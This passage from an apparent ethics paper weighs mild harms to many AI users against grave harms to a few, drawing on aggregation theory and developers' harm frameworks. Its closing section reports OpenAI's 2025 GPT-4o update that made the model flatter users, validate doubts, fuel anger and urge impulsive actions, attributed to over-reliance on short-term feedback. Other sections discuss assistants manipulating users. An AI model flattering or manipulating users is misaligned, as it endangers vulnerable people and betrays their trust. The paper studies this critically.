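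A rare grave harm can also matter more to a full aggregator than the mild harm that everyone suffers. In the example of the fixed cost, a billion users each lost ten seconds. An expected loss of 2.1 minutes is more than twelve times as large. If *p* is each user's chance of grave harm and *G* is the size of that harm, the full aggregator should tolerate the fault only if

*h* + *pG* ≤ *C*/*N*.

The term *pG* is easy to miss because a developer can measure *h* in a small trial, but a trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly include no victims of grave harm. The developer would need about 30 million users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, and would also have to recognise that the assistant had caused the harm.

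### Effects beyond individual users

In all four cases, we found the effect of the tendency by multiplying a harm or a risk by the number of users. McKenna and Hartzog call this "scale is more", and contrast it with "scale is different", where new kinds of effect appear as an activity grows. Their examples of the second include vaccination and misinformation. Once enough people are vaccinated, a disease can no longer spread easily, and this protection is not a sum of small amounts that each vaccinated person already had. One false story misleads the people who believe it, but enough false stories can make people doubt that they can find the truth about anything.

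A mild tendency in a widely used model can give some individuals strong claims. McKenna and Hartzog discuss an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about arbitrary hiring decisions. If each employer has its own arbitrary preferences, an applicant rejected by one may suit another. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same people may be unable to find work anywhere. A slight bias against a certain writing style could have this effect if one AI model screened most job applications. Each rejection would be a modest setback, but someone shut out of a whole career has a serious complaint. An anti-aggregationist can give that complaint full weight if the developer considers what happens to the applicant across all employers.

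Other effects may leave no individual much worse off. Suppose 100 million people vote in an election, and a widely used assistant slightly favours one of the two candidates. If it persuades one voter in two hundred to switch to that candidate, those 500,000 votes are enough to overturn a lead of 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. The voters who switched may have suffered no harm, and most of the others never noticed the bias. The loss per user could be close to zero, so a developer who multiplied it by the number of users would conclude that the bias hardly mattered.

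A full aggregator can include the effect on the election by adding a separate term, *E*(*N*), for harms that depend on how many people use the model but are not part of any user's individual loss. Leaving aside the rare grave harms, the developer should then correct the fault if

*Nh* + *E*(*N*) > *C*.

This could justify correcting a tendency that users enjoy, for which *h* is negative. It also means that tolerance need not fall in proportion to the number of users, because *E*(*N*) might stay near zero until the model has many millions of users and then rise steeply.

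Anti-aggregationists have to restate the same concern as a complaint that some individual could make. Each citizen could object that an AI company's product had distorted the choice of her government, and this may be a strong complaint even if the new government leaves her no poorer. Partial aggregators could count it too. Both groups would find it harder to object to a gradual loss of variety in public opinion if everyone remains free to think as she likes and nobody's life goes noticeably worse. They would need to show that the loss eventually damages individuals, perhaps because a society that has stopped hearing objections makes worse decisions.

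Scale can also reduce harm. McKenna and Hartzog observe that when a practice becomes common, people may adapt to it. If everyone knew that AI models flatter their users, people might learn to discount the praise, and *h* would fall as *N* grew. But in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed a reply came from an AI model rather than a person trusted it less, yet the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. The experiment involved a single reply, so it doesn't show whether people would become more sceptical after years of use.

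## Which view should govern decisions by developers and regulators

Legislators and developers mostly see statistics, not the individual people a rescuer sees. Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) that this makes utilitarianism suitable for public decisions, even if it is a poor guide to private life. If he is right, an institution might be right to add up small harms in a way that would be wrong for a rescuer.

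### Why institutions add things up

Goodin thinks we want officials to have the qualities that make utilitarianism unattractive as a personal code. It would hurt our feelings if a friend calculated the effects of every kind gesture, but an official who ignored the effects of a policy would be irresponsible. We also expect officials to be impartial, even though we expect our friends to favour us.

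Officials also have little choice but to judge a policy by its general effects, because they rarely know how it will affect any particular person. They know "averages and aggregates". A law that makes everyone wear seat belts will prevent many more deaths than it causes, but a few people will burn to death in cars they would otherwise have been thrown clear of, and legislators cannot find out who those people are. A developer choosing the default manner of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position.

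However, Goodin admits that none of this forces officials to be utilitarians. It shows only that those who already want to be utilitarians should choose general rules rather than calculate case by case. An official could use the same statistics to find the option with the lowest risk for the person most at risk. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, observe that institutions rely on shortcuts when they have to consider many people, but adding everything up is only one such shortcut, and dividing things equally is another.

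The argument is also weaker for developers than for legislators. A seat-belt law applies to everyone alike, but an assistant can answer a distressed user differently from a cheerful one. Developers also lack an official's mandate. In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (2009), Goodin extends the duty to think as a utilitarian to citizens and voters because they too act in a public capacity, but no one has given that role to a company that trades off its users' interests against each other.

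Cost-benefit analysis gives institutions a ready-made method for adding up harms and benefits. Officials list the costs and benefits of each option, measure them in a single unit, usually money, and choose the option with the greatest net benefit. Wolff, in *Making the World Safe for Utilitarianism*, reports that British officials valued the prevention of one death at a little over a million pounds when he was writing. He gives the method a qualified defence, arguing that anyone can check and dispute its figures, whereas a decision based on an official's judgement may conceal prejudice or lazy thinking. He adds that public deliberation is too slow for the many routine decisions officials make, and that Rawls never meant them to choose the site of an airport by asking only what would be best for the worst-off.

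Numerical estimates can also hide bias. Wolff found that estimates of the annual cost of one problem gambler ranged from £373 to £35,300, and he suspects that people produce such estimates to support policies they already favour. A developer estimating the harm done by its own product will face the same temptation, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the calculation.

### When summing is fair to each person

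Wolff defends cost-benefit analysis as a way of making decisions, not as a theory of right and wrong. He thinks it is safe only under four conditions:

- *Many chances:* similar decisions come up regularly.
- *Recoverable loss:* nobody suffers a loss from which it is very difficult or impossible to recover.
- *True odds:* people's actual results match the stated probabilities in the long run, so no group keeps losing.
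- *Weak commensurability:* officials can compare the different gains and losses well enough to make the decision.

He illustrates the idea with a weekly choice between a certain £100 and an even chance of £300. Over a year, someone who always gambles can expect £7,800, while someone who always takes the certain option gets £5,200. The gambler has about a 99 per cent chance of ending up with more. Even a cautious person should therefore gamble every week, as long as she can afford to lose some weeks. When public decisions meet the four conditions, each person's own gains will probably outweigh her own losses over time. Officials can then add up everyone's gains and losses without sacrificing anyone, and an anti-aggregationist has no reason to object.

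Decisions about an assistant's manner often come close to meeting these conditions. A developer makes many such decisions, and a user who loses a few seconds from one may save a few from another. But the odds do not hold if the same lonely or heavy users lose every time, and the loss cannot be recovered if the assistant contributes to a suicide. Wolff admits he has not worked out how to treat small risks of death. A project as large as building for the Olympics will almost certainly kill at least one worker, yet few people think that is enough reason to cancel it.

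### Power that one can justify to each person

When Wolff's conditions fail, someone may suffer a grave loss that later gains will not make up for, and can ask what justifies it. Goodin offers two replies on behalf of utilitarians. First, they count everyone equally and, because an extra pound usually matters less to people who have more, they tend to favour a fairly equal distribution. Second, the public will find out about any standing policy. If hospitals had a policy of killing one person to give her organs to several others, everyone would fear being next, and the harm from that fear would outweigh the benefit of the transplants.

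Neither reply helps much with small harms at scale. We can't use the diminishing value of money to work out how many headaches are as bad as a death. Publicity protects people only if they are frightened, and a policy that killed ten of a billion users would expose each of them to a risk of one in a hundred million. Most would not worry about a risk that small, so fear would add little to the utilitarian's total of harm.

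Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the idea that AI systems should satisfy the sum of everyone's preferences. Its defenders often appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

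*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single number can represent everything a person values, or that we can compare such numbers between people without a further moral argument. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. To give everyone equal weight, he needed a separate argument about what someone would choose if she might turn out to be anyone.

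Developers already combine preferences when they train models on people's ratings of answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that uses each person's ranking of the options but not the strength of their preferences. When there are two answers, the one more people prefer wins. If 900 people slightly prefer a flattering answer that badly hurts the other 100, the flattering answer wins. A full aggregator should object to this as much as a contractualist, because the count leaves out the size of the harm.

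Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. Developers should be able to justify these standards to each person "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". If a system exercises power over people, its standards must be legitimate as well as fair. For example, most users might enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might have a right to veto it. When people seriously disagree about whether an answer is harmful, a developer might give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, which is close to pairwise comparison.

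This is a good account of whom a developer must answer to, but it does not settle how much the number of people affected should matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly, to cover bargains for mutual advantage as well as Scanlon's theory. People negotiating a standard might well agree to add up trivial losses, since under Wolff's conditions everyone would gain. They might also agree to accept small risks of death, as people do on the roads. When real agreement is impossible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what people would agree to, but full and partial aggregators will answer that question differently.

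They also point out that people do not all have to use the same system. If an assistant's behaviour hardly affects anyone else, each user can choose whether it compliments them. That would settle many disputes about manner without anyone having to add up harms and benefits across users. It would not protect a user in a crisis who chose the flattering assistant, or the people she quarrelled with on its advice.

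### Whether public acceptance favours partial aggregation

Another argument is that public policy needs public acceptance. Large majorities in surveys refuse to let any number of minor ailments outweigh a death, and Voorhoeve sees the same judgement in the anger at Oregon's ranking. An institution that openly made such trades would lose the public's trust, and people might stop obeying its rules or using its product.

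This is a reason not to trade lives for trivial benefits, but it does not favour partial aggregation over other views that also prohibit such trades. In most surveys, only a minority also thought that enough cases of a serious condition could outweigh a death. Public opinion is also inconsistent, since most people accept speed limits that lead to more deaths for the sake of convenience. And the surveys were about hospital budgets, so people might judge a company that gains from the harm more severely.

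Even if the public accepted every verdict of the relevance view, the verdicts might not be consistent with one another. Norcross, Parfit and Halstead object that the view makes choices depend on options the agent will not take, as in the earlier choice between lost fingers and paraplegia. The agent there has to find out whether she could also save a dying person, even though she will not save him either way.

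Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality sometimes works in the same way. In his example, the government asks people to take in asylum seekers. You have a spare room but would rather live alone, and you may, because taking someone in would be generous but is not required. Then an old acquaintance asks to stay for a few months, as you once promised he could. You may not break the promise just to go on living alone, but you may break it to house an asylum seeker. Since you may no longer live alone, you decide to house the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request has made it wrong for you to live alone, even though you turn him down.

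The example shows that it can be reasonable for a choice to depend on an option one rejects. This dependence is more worrying in an institution, where someone sets the agenda. Under the relevance view, a manager who wanted to fix a minor fault affecting many users could leave the repair of a fatal fault off the agenda so that the minor claims counted. A colleague who wanted to fix a moderately serious fault could put the fatal one back on, without intending to repair it, so that the minor claims no longer counted. Goodin argues that public rules should be few and simple enough for people to learn and apply without help. By that standard, the elaborate procedures philosophers have devised to avoid the worst results of partial aggregation would make poor public rules, even if they led to the right decisions.

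### A developer is not a bystander

In the rescue cases, the agent did not cause the harm, gains nothing from it and cannot help everyone. A developer whose model has a mild fault may differ in all three respects.

Most writers on aggregation set aside harms that the agent causes, though Norcross accepts killing to prevent enough headaches. So when partial aggregators say that a thousand cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, they are not claiming that we may cause the death to prevent the paraplegia.

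Under Voorhoeve's test, a smaller claim counts against a larger one only if the person who has it could permissibly put it first. Someone facing paraplegia may save her legs rather than save a stranger from a fatal illness, but few people think she may kill the stranger to save her legs. If the same test applies to harm that an agent causes, fewer benefits will count against a death. A benefit large enough to justify leaving someone unrescued might therefore not justify releasing a model that kills someone.

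Without a limit, this reasoning would rule out vaccines that kill a few children but improve every child's prospects. Causing harm therefore matters most when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit, as when an assistant's flattery pleases most users and endangers a few. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is less useful when both harms come from the same product, because the developer then causes harm whichever option it chooses.

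A developer may also profit from the fault, for example if flattered users come back more often. A full aggregator has to count that profit as a benefit. A contractualist can reply that a company has only a weak complaint about losing money it earned by making its users worse off.

Developers can often correct a harmful tendency, and doing so may take only some staff time or a delayed release. In the rescue cases, by contrast, helping one group means abandoning the other. On all of these views, a developer should correct the tendency if the burden is small enough. A company that presents the choice as one user's safety against everyone else's enjoyment should therefore have to show that it could not have provided both.

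Some faults may also be wrong however much or little harm they cause. If an assistant manipulates each of a hundred million users into spending an extra penny, each loses almost nothing, but all of them could object that the company treated them as something to steer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a good assistant does not manipulate people, because it lets their values change through reflection and exploration. On this view, neither the total loss nor the loss to each user explains what is wrong. Goodin's utilitarian official would have to base any objection on the manipulation's effects, such as a general loss of trust.

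A prohibition on manipulation would still need limits. It is hard to say when an encouraging tone becomes manipulation, and no developer can guarantee that a model will never manipulate any of a billion users, so if a single lapse were enough to forbid a release, no company could release anything. A more workable rule would forbid developers from training models to manipulate people and require them to remove manipulative patterns once they find them. A needless compliment would probably not break this rule, but a company might well break it by keeping a pattern of agreement because it made users dependent on the assistant.

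### A two-step standard

Wolff suggests combining cost-benefit analysis with protection for individuals in "two waves of policy". One wave maximises net benefits, and the other compensates people who were already badly off, ideally at the same time. He finds a similar idea in Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who advised anyone introducing the printing press to Tripoli or Greece to find equally good work for the scribes it would replace.

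Compensation can make up for lost wages but not for a lost life, so protection against grave harm has to come before the decision. A standard of this kind could have two steps:

1. Reject any option that would leave someone with a grave complaint, if another option would not.
2. Among the options that remain, choose the one with the greatest total benefit.

This standard resembles a theory that guarantees basic liberties and a social minimum and otherwise maximises utility. According to Wolff, Rawls thought that theory the most plausible alternative to his own. The table compares the standard with the three views, using the same invented strengths as before, 100 for a death, 40 for paraplegia and 0.01 for a headache. A complaint counts as grave if its strength is at least 25, and the relevance view has a cut-off of one quarter.

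| What the agent can prevent | Full aggregation | Anti-aggregation | Relevance view | Two-step standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death, or a billion headaches | The headaches | The death | The death | The death |
| One death, or three cases of paraplegia | The paraplegia | The death | The paraplegia | The paraplegia |
| A billion losses of 5 seconds, or a million losses of 36 seconds | The 5-second losses | The 36-second losses | The 36-second losses | The 5-second losses |
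| One harm of 25, or a million harms of 24 | The million harms | The one harm | The million harms | The one harm |
| Two deaths, or one death and a billion headaches | The death and the headaches | A tie, unless numbers break ties | The two deaths | The death and the headaches |

The two-step standard gives the popular verdicts in the first two rows. In the third, it avoids the odd conclusion that users should lose about 158 years in total because five seconds each is too little to count. But in the fourth, it has the same problem near the cutoff as Liao and Lim's fixed threshold.

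The result in the last row is worse. Someone will die whichever option the agent chooses, so the first step rejects neither. A billion headaches then outweigh the second death. A developer with a billion users will often be in this position, since almost any version of its model may contribute to somebody's death.

The obvious fix is to add up the grave complaints separately and consider smaller ones only if the grave totals are equal. The agent would then prevent the two deaths. This version also avoids the circular preferences of the relevance view, provided the size of each harm does not depend on which options are available. But estimates of deaths are almost never exactly equal, so the smaller complaints would almost never be considered. If a developer expected one version of a model to contribute to 10 deaths a year and another to 10.01, the developer would have to choose the first,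 no matter how much more time other users lost as a result.

A developer could instead set a limit on risk. Suppose a user has a grave complaint only if a version of the model gives her more than a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. A tendency that gives each of a billion users a one-in-ten-million chance would pass the first step. The hundred expected deaths a year would then count in the second step, where enough small pleasures could outweigh them. This version of the standard therefore allows a trade that partial aggregators who judge *ex post* wanted to rule out.

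The limit works better when risk is concentrated. In the earlier example, making an assistant blunter would save each user a minute but expose each of 100,000 lonely users to a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death. The first step would rule out that correction, provided that leaving the assistant alone put nobody over the limit. But the developer has to assess lonely users separately to see this, because averaged over a billion people, the ten expected deaths are a risk of one in a hundred million, well within the limit.

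A developer could therefore pass the test by not examining the risks to particular groups, so a regulator would have to specify which groups to examine. The regulator could not keep asking for finer groups, because if a developer knew enough to predict each victim, some users would face certain death, and the first step would forbid almost any version that had a safer alternative for those users. The limit and the groups would have to be set publicly and in advance, as a compromise between protecting people and allowing useful products. That makes the standard less principled than it looks, but a regulator could apply it, and a company could not easily change it to get the result it wanted.

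### What developers say they do

OpenAI had to deal with a tendency of this kind in 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

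OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* cites ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to explain why "a single default can't capture every preference", not to multiply a small harm by 500 million. It attributes the model's sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback, which includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Goodin would regard that as adding up the wrong thing, because he wants officials to promote people's basic interests and not just satisfy their current preferences.

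Each view of aggregation gives a reason to withdraw the update, because it threatened both mild harm to many users and grave harm to a few, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version within days. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show which view OpenAI holds. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that developers should test a model's personality quirks as they would any safety risk. Such testing would help find risks of grave harm before a release, but a company still needs some way to decide how much mild harm is too much.

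Anthropic described how it assesses harms from AI in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025). According to a summary by Plushcap, a website that condenses company posts, Anthropic considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and harms to individual autonomy. For each, it looks at factors such as likelihood, scale, the populations affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes and how feasible mitigation is.

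This list covers much of what separates a developer from a bystander. Causality and the technology's contribution bear on whether the company is doing harm or failing to prevent it. Feasibility bears on whether it could simply correct the fault, and autonomy on whether it is manipulating people. But the summary includes no weights or order of priority. Two employees could agree about every factor and still disagree about whether a small loss to a hundred million users matters more than a serious injury to one. The constitution Anthropic later wrote for Claude also lacks weights and an order of priority.

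*Building safeguards for Claude* describes a "Unified Harm Framework" that guides Anthropic's policy on how people may use Claude. Anthropic has other rules for the gravest risks. *Voluntary commitments* describes a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, under which Anthropic assesses models in tiers for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic also updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, in February 2026.

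Using strict thresholds for the gravest dangers and judgement for everything else somewhat resembles the two-step standard, but the tiers measure what a model can do, not how strong a complaint any individual would have. A tendency that led to a few deaths a year among lonely users might never reach a threshold designed for catastrophes, and would then fall under the general list of factors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule for weighing the number of people harmed against the severity of the harm.
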